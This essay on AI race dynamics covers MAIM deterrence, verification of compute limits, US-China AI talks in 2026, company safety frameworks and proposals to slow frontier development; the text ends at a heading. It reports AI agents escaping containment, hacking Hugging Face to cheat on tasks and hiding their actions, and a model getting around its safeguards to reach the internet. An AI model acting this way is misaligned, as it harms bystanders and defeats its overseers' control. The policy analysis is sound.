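Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI already has a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it might use the AI to dominate them or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start one.

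Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to begin with espionage, to find out what to hit. It might then try covert sabotage, for example by having an insider tamper with training data, or by degrading a training run so subtly that the finished model is merely disappointing. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station, which the owner would notice. They think the next step, missile strikes on the data centre itself, would probably be unnecessary. A desperate rival could also threaten targets unrelated to AI. A developer could bury its data centre for protection, but this would take years longer and cost far more, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

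For this to be stable, each side should know in advance what the other would do and why, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a wider war. Data centres should be built far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. Governments also need to see enough of each other's AI projects to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business, which is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections. They say they are describing incentives that exist anyway and trying to make them less dangerous, not advocating attacks.

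Failure would harm a state far less under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. Suppose that a state would gain 100 from a successful AI project and lose 1 from a sabotaged one. Even if sabotage worked 95 per cent of the time, each attempt would gain the state about 4 on average, so it should keep trying. If a failed nuclear first strike would lose it 1,000, the same 5 per cent chance of success would mean an average loss of about 945, so it should not strike. Saboteurs could make failure worse by threatening more than the AI project, but that would also make a wider war more likely.

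### Would the deterrent work?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that a race to superintelligence could lead to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be much less clear. Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, but developers may reach superintelligence through a long series of training runs, none of which looks very different from the one before.

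*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics including Wildeford and Delaney, treats "intelligence recursion" as the most plausible path to dominance. The term means fully autonomous AI research, whereas today AI assists human researchers. A red line at full autonomy is easy to state, but outsiders may find it hard to tell when a company has crossed it, because the company could move from assisted to autonomous research in many small steps. METR's staff could study Anthropic's progress from inside the company, but a foreign spy agency would have to judge from much less information.

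MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that any such regime assumes rivals can monitor and interrupt AI progress at a stage early enough to prevent AI smarter than humans. If governments set the red line at autonomous research, they might have only weeks to act after someone crossed it. If they set it much earlier, such as at the largest training runs, they would be threatening to attack companies for what several already do. MIRI compares MAIM with a 2023 proposal by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Under that proposal, governments would at least have agreed on the rule before anyone enforced it.

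The effect of sabotage is also uncertain. Stuxnet, the malware that America and Israel are widely believed to have created, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. An AI developer could recover faster than either country if it kept copies of its model at several sites. Still, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, and a government that expected repeated disruption might prefer to negotiate.

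Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal. Neither country attacked. China now has hundreds of warheads and America has thousands, so a threat to bomb either country's data centres might not be credible.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the stakes would be much higher than in earlier disputes. States can bear most military disadvantages, but a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would do little to reassure Russia, for example. This is a good reason to expect threats from leaders who believe superintelligence is close. But leaders who regard it as science fiction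 won't make threats in time, and threats won't deter them.

Researchers at RAND have proposed ways to keep the peace that don't depend on threatening an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) concentrates on resilience. It draws on the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and argues that America should make its AI industry tough enough that an enemy would gain little by attacking it.

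That conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable. America and the Soviet Union chose vulnerability in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences so that each could still retaliate against the other. But the treaty protected a balance that already existed. With AI, the better choice depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive lead. If so, well-protected data centres would help that country finish building it. If not, rivals can survive the transition, and resilience removes a temptation to strike first. In either case, resilient data centres wouldn't prevent loss of control, and could make a misaligned AI harder to shut down.

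### Verifying a limit on advanced AI

Governments might prefer a treaty to a standing threat of sabotage, but each would want to check that the other was obeying it. Most proposals limit computing power because, unlike the other ingredients of a frontier model, it depends on large, expensive hardware made in very few places. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

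Inspectors could begin by registering chips at the factory and tracking them to their owners, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping records of chip sales, checking that the chips are where their owners say they are, and building location checks into the chips' software. These measures would miss chips that smugglers have already moved. China would also have to let inspectors into its chip factories, and America would presumably have to do the same.

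Inspectors at a data centre could compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and check the cables for the very fast connections that training a large model requires. It would be harder to tell what the chips were doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a method that might not require the owner to reveal its secrets. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a log of its training. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, and the developer would have to repeat parts of the training under supervision to show that its log accounted for those chips' fingerprints.

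Inspectors wouldn't need to check many chips. If 5 per cent of a country's registered chips were being used in an illegal training run, a random sample of 90 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. But sampling can't find unregistered chips, and today's chips would need new software or hardware to record the fingerprints securely.

All three kinds of check become less effective as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power required for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to the government. At a realistic speed, 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take a little over three months to reach that limit.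 The table shows how many H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time a few years later. The last column shows the number if AI researchers double the pace of algorithmic progress.

| Years after the treaty | Chips required if the requirement halves every 8 months | Chips required if it halves every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 10,600 | 3,750 |
| 2 | 3,750 | 470 |
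| 3 | 1,330 | 60 |

A cluster of 3,750 chips would use about 5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories, so it would be hard to identify by satellite. It would also be much easier to smuggle 3,750 chips than 30,000. Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but inspectors would then have to visit many more data centres, including those of universities and hospitals. A treaty could also restrict research into algorithms, but inspectors can't count ideas as they can chips. Even a perfect limit on new training runs would leave developers free to use existing models to do research, and that work might look like any other use of a chatbot.

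Staff may be able to reveal activity that technical monitoring misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining security features in chips and separate monitoring devices with methods that rely on staff, such as whistleblower protection. A secret project would employ many engineers, any of whom might talk. However, the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden from most of the world until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

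A treaty on computing power would therefore be easier to verify in its first year than in its fifth. It could still be worth having if governments used the time to make AI safer. How much cheating they could tolerate would also depend on how bad they thought a race would be, as the models of restraint show.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, before any other country had a bomb, America proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The proposal grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a committee including Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department that March. The committee thought inspection alone would fail, because countries that owned uranium mines and enrichment plants would still be rivals, and inspectors would have to guess whether a legal plant served an illegal purpose. It wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous facility, so that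 a country that seized one or built its own would reveal that it was breaking the agreement.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added that countries that broke the rules would be punished, and that no country could veto the punishment. America would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and insisted on keeping its veto. From its point of view, the American plan would have opened its territory to foreigners while America alone had the bomb. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan went no further. Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb, and they tested one in August 1949.

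Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same problem with inspection, since a legal data centre could be used illegally. International ownership of the largest data centres would address this problem, as it would have for uranium plants, but the private companies that own those data centres in America would have to give them up.

America and China would also face the problem of who goes first. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither country would have to give it up, which makes agreement easier than it was in 1946. But if both froze their computing power at current levels, China would have to accept staying behind. If both accepted the same limit, America would give up the lead that the AI Action Plan exists to protect. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice and decided to catch up first, accepting limits on its missiles only in 1972, when it had about as many as America.

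### What America and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi reached a much smaller agreement at the White House in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. In the American text, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's possible benefits and harms. They would hold the next round "by November 2026" and open "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's text is almost identical, but it puts the next round "in November" and uses "AI" throughout instead of Trump's preferred term.

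Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people have likened the US-China AI incident channel to the Cold War hotline. But the 1971 US-Soviet agreement specified which incidents the two sides had to report, while the White House text on the channel doesn't define an incident, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, it isn't clear that Washington would have to tell Beijing. In mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

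The agreement also sets no limits. It covers exchanges about testing models and reporting incidents but includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

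Talking could still be useful. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis forces them to. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, and analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The 1963 hotline was also a small step, and SALT I came nine years later.

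On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The leaders met on 19 November, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Analysts told CNA that the new chip restrictions would test the truce (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

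By Bessent's account, the main result on AI was a promise about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". These are different promises, because the first would seem to rule out drones that pick their own targets, like those in Ukraine, while the second would allow them as long as a person had ordered the operation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the promise will work. It would also be very hard to verify, because an army could change its software to remove the step at which a person approves an attack.

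The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention a military promise, the dialogue or the incident channel. The leaders discussed AI in November, but neither this article nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks describes a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether their officials held the promised exchange on testing.

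Bessent saw no conflict between the military promise and the race, and said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

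## Is the underlying problem one of institutions?

Even if Trump and Xi met in Miami and settled every dispute over AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. Each would gain by releasing a model first, and a badly tested model could harm people who had never bought it. Some researchers therefore blame the incentives of companies and states, and weak oversight of both. They think rivalry with China makes the problem worse, but that companies in a single country with no foreign rival would have it too.

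The scramble after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 came close to that situation, since competition among American companies was enough to make Google and Microsoft hurry, without a Chinese competitor. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, with an advertisement in which Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong. Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. Within two weeks, the Bing chatbot had threatened users and urged a journalist to leave his wife, and Microsoft had limited conversations to five questions.

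### Harm without a culprit

People often divide the risks of AI into misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system does something its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, although the causes often arise earlier. They add "structural" risk, which comes from the incentives and pressures around a technology. AI can change those pressures, for example by making a government doubt its nuclear deterrent, and the pressures can also change how people build and use AI.

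One way to recognise a structural risk is to imagine replacing the person who made the fatal decision with someone more careful. If the danger would be much the same, the cause lies in the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope got so steep than what set off the slide.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also trying to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A more cautious engineer would have faced the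 same pressure from the chief executive and the market.

The backup driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, so a structural cause doesn't rule out individual blame. Structural causes are also easy to find afterward, since nearly every bad decision has some incentive behind it. The idea is most useful for identifying a particular incentive and predicting that people will behave differently once somebody changes it.

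### Why most products are reasonably safe

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they don't compete by skipping clinical trials. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, thought the most likely reason was that companies in established industries pay for much of the harm their products cause. Customers avoid a brand with a bad reputation, injured people sue, and regulators can fine a company or keep its product off the market. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted that these forces would work as well on AI companies.

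This matters more when companies compete. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a company $10 million and prevent $30 million of expected harm. If courts and customers would make the company bear half of that harm, testing saves it $15 million, so it tests. But if a rival would use the month to take $8 million of its business, testing costs the company $18 million and saves it only $15 million, so it skips the test.

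The rival gains the $8 million, so it isn't a loss to society, and skipping the test leaves society as a whole $20 million worse off. If the company had to bear all of the harm, it would test despite the rival, so competition does damage in this example only because the company bears just half of the harm.

AI companies may bear much less than half of the losses their models cause. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and even its developer may not know, because nobody can fully explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Many of the people a model might harm aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Courts can make a company pay only what it owns, so a company worth $1 trillion has no more financial reason to prevent a $50 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one. Regulators have trouble judging the technology, and companies can move abroad. If progress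 is very fast, a disaster could also come before anyone has learned much from smaller failures.

Askell and colleagues conclude that careful development is a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them test properly, but each may still cut corners if it expects the others to, as in the formal models of racing. Some collective action problems don't need solving. Shops in a price war would all prefer higher prices, but customers benefit from the lower ones, and antitrust law exists partly to stop shops from agreeing to raise them. When AI companies compete by skipping tests, however, they put other people at risk. They could agree on minimum tests and still compete on everything else.

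Such cooperation is easier if companies trust each other, gain a lot when all cooperate and lose a lot when none does. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only one to cooperate and gains little by being the only one to cheat.

Askell and colleagues admit that their analysis is pessimistic. They assume that coming first is a big advantage, although a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. They also mostly treat companies as caring only about profit. They don't believe this is true, and they warn that treating companies this way could make it true.

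### What the companies have written down

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. The frameworks are unusually direct evidence about competition, because some include rules for when a rival is less careful. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider how much risk their models add to the risk from competitors' models.

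OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon drew criticism.

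OpenAI's reasoning is sound for some dangers. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for making a poison, a refusal from OpenAI's model protects few people. But a rule like this could let one careless company lower everybody's standards. Suppose four companies' safeguards each stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a fifth company releases a model whose safeguards stop 60 per cent. The other four could drop to 61 per cent and still be more protective than the fifth. The reasoning also fails for loss of control, because a second misaligned model is a new danger whatever the first one does.

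In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to stop training and releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptable. The company attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

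Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It makes the same promise when it has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise applies if a reckless rival is close behind, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. This is roughly how a sensible player behaves in a stag hunt, holding back only if the others do or if it can do so without falling behind.

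Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change to Anthropic's policy was smaller than it looked. The 2023 policy already had an exception for extreme emergencies, which Anthropic later widened to cover cases where a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards. Instead of promising strong future safeguards and reserving the right to weaken them, it now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

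Other companies have moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) said in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at danger thresholds. The institute isn't a neutral judge, since its chair thinks the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", but anyone can check the claim by comparing the old and new frameworks.

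### Which causes are on record

Anthropic's case is the best evidence that competition weakened a safety rule, because the company itself cited "heightened competition", along with a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Even so, a company would probably rather blame its rivals than its investors, and Anthropic had other reasons for rewriting its policy. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also argued that the highest security standards aren't currently achievable.

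There is less evidence about testing time. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition is a plausible cause, but people have inferred it from the timing. OpenAI's framework suggests another possible cause, which is that the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. The length of a review doesn't show whether it has become less thorough or just more efficient.

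The effect of investors is also mostly an inference. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and that Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion over five years. Investors will want a return on that money, which gives companies a strong reason to keep releasing better models. But Mills doesn't identify a test that anyone skipped for that reason.

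Martin points out in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell in September after the heads of rival companies called for slower development. Companies therefore have some idea of what restraint would cost them. But Sam Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, which is hard to explain if its leaders care only about money.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all called for slower development within nine hours. This fits the collective action account well, because companies wouldn't need to ask for a common limit if they were happy with the risks they were taking or could safely slow down alone. Martin thinks the labs see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will slow down without some assurance about the other.

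### The case against treating AI as an emergency

Governments have stopped races to the bottom before. In the early nineteenth century, American steamboat owners ran their boilers at dangerous pressures to outrun their competitors, and exploding boilers killed many passengers. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838. Deaths fell after it passed a much stronger one in 1852, under which inspectors tested boilers and licensed engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, cite steamboats, meatpacking and garment factories as industries in which regulation ended such a race, and they expect it to work on AI companies too.

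Their essay is the fullest rejection of the idea that AI is an emergency. They call AI a normal technology, meaning that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They offer this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They still consider AI important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

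The prediction depends on people adopting new technology slowly. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing new methods, building products with them, and the spread of those products. He stresses the gap between models and useful products. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the factories around the new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades too, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous, and this would give regulators time to learn.

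They recommend resilience, which means having many separate defences so that society can absorb failures nobody predicted. For example, an email filter can catch a scam even if the developer of the model that wrote the scam did nothing to prevent it. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because everyone would then depend on those few. As Jotwell notes, they don't object to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so the essay answers only part of the arms-race argument.

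Events in 2026 have made one of their assumptions look doubtful. AI developers can use their models at once to build the next ones, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt them. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own progress, which suggests that the delay before a new model is put to use is short inside an AI company.

Most of the pressures that make ordinary products safe also don't apply to models that companies use internally, because customers never see them. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that, according to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, companies have often not deployed safeguards on their internal models.

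The most serious example so far came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. According to Martin, they also concealed their actions. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's work, and Askell and colleagues had warned that AI companies would spend too little on protecting bystanders.

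Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that containing software is ordinary security engineering. METR and Redwood Research also investigated the incident much as crash investigators would, and the essay favours institutions that do this kind of work. Their latest general answer to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, dates from September 2025, before any of this happened. In it they try to clear up common misreadings and compare their view with the much faster "AI 2027" scenario. They are expanding the essay into a book due in 2027.

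Some of their advice would still be good if their prediction were wrong, because separate defences are useful however fast AI improves. Relying on ordinary regulation is riskier. Congress took fourteen years to replace its weak steamboat law with a strong one, and AI could help design more capable AI during a delay that long.

### When the competitor is abroad

Congress, which could regulate every steamboat on the Mississippi, has no authority over data centres in China. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that states, unlike companies, have no legitimate authority above them to impose rules. A strict American law might slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones. Askell and colleagues add that companies can move to another country, so governments might compete to have the loosest rules. Better domestic institutions will not reassure anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a disaster.

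Rivals have nevertheless built institutions that restrained both sides. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. America and the Soviet Union joined the protocol, and China followed in 1991. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes, so countries were better off economically if they joined.

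Some factories cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after a crackdown.

A government can also influence foreign companies by restricting access to its market. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards for airlines, and America restricts flights by airlines from countries whose regulators don't meet them. So an airline that wants to land in New York has a reason to want a competent regulator at home. Governments could make similar demands of foreign AI companies that want to sell to their citizens.

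These precedents suit commercial AI better than superintelligence. A factory that broke the Montreal Protocol could make foam more cheaply, and the ozone layer could withstand the few years it took to find the violators. A government that broke an agreement on superintelligence might hope for a decisive lead, and it wouldn't need access to other countries' markets because it could use the system at home. In the terms Askell and colleagues use, cheating on the ozone treaty brought little advantage and exposed the other members to little loss, whereas both could be enormous with superintelligence.

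### Two levels of one problem

"Arms race" and "institutional failure" mostly describe the same problem at different levels. An engineer skips a test because a manager is rushing to beat a rival company, and the government lets both companies rush because it is worried about China. People at each level can honestly blame the level above. An arms race between states is also an institutional failure in a broad sense, since it happens partly because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop.

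The two descriptions do conflict over what one government can achieve alone. An American safety law may do little except reduce America's lead if American companies are hurrying mainly because of China. If they are hurrying mainly because of each other, the same law could make everyone safer without a treaty, because it would apply to all of them.

Researchers could look for evidence in the timing of companies' decisions, such as whether they bring releases forward after an American rival's launch or after a Chinese one. If Chinese developers fell much further behind, companies that had been racing China should slow down. An unchanged pace would suggest that they had been racing each other.

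In the safety index, Anthropic got a C+ and xAI failed, as did DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. American companies all have the same Chinese rivals, so that rivalry can't explain the differences between their grades, though it might still be lowering all of them. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause commitment also concerned other developers in general, and its closest competitors are American.

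Foreign rivalry seems to matter more to the government, since Trump has resisted the companies' call for a slowdown for fear of helping China. So domestic competition may better explain why companies cut corners, while the race with China may better explain why Washington lets them, if officials mean what they say about that race.

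## What would fixing the institutions involve, and what happened when it was tried in 2026?

People who blame weak institutions for the dangers of AI want to change what a developer gains by neglecting safety. They would make companies report risks, let in outside auditors, disclose accidents and pay for the harm they cause. Some would also make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. In autumn 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said they wanted such limits, and a few companies adopted some of them voluntarily.

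### How the remedies change incentives

A company that has to publish a risk report can't as easily ignore its staff's warnings, because the report may later be evidence against it. In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The report also has to come early enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, so a report OpenAI wrote only when it was about to sell a model might have come too late.

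A company can leave things out of its own report, so most proposals add an outside auditor. But an auditor the company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited polluted less.

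Incident reporting has a similar problem, because a company that admits to an accident looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet about one. If the law requires every company to report, honesty puts a company at less of a disadvantage, and its rivals can fix the same weakness before it causes them trouble.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, which can make it worthwhile to run tests the company would otherwise skip. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI safety law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei on this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees. If obeying the law were a complete defence, a company would have no financial reason to deal with a danger that lawmakers hadn't thought of. Mowshowitz adds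 that liability isn't enough on its own.

A speed limit reduces what a company loses by being careful. If every frontier developer had to wait two months before using a new model for research, each could spend that time testing the model without falling behind. But a company would still gain by finishing training early, so the wait wouldn't stop it from rushing the training.

### The September proposal

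In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He gave two reasons for writing then. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, although the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's hardware and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

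Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He wrote that studying alignment in the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those failures directly. He thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

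Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He said the steps didn't have to happen strictly in that order, and he committed Anthropic to the first immediately.

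OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft did too, but that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

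### Why an agreement to slow down can look like a cartel

Less than a week after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported on 18 September.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can claim three times their losses. If AI companies agree to release better models later, chatbot subscribers can complain that they are getting a worse product for the same money. But similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement. The companies can reply that each was responding openly to an essay anyone could read, and that the law protects their right to lobby the government for regulation.

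An agreement between the companies may be illegal even if their motives are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

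A writer in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that policymakers could give them clearer protection. A coordinated pause is the hardest case, because it would restrict the companies' most profitable products. At least one leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, but its lawyers might be nervous about letting it discuss the details with those rivals. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman has said safety work needn't wait for one.

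The history of car pollution supports the case against an antitrust exemption. American carmakers agreed in the 1950s to share their research on reducing smog. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the arrangement to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. AI companies allowed to discuss the speed of development might also discuss prices or wages, or agree to postpone an expensive safeguard. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

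Guidance seems a reasonable answer for ordinary safety work, such as sharing test methods or warning each other about attacks. It might not be enough for a joint slowdown, since private plaintiffs can sue even if the government has no objection. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

### The White House accord

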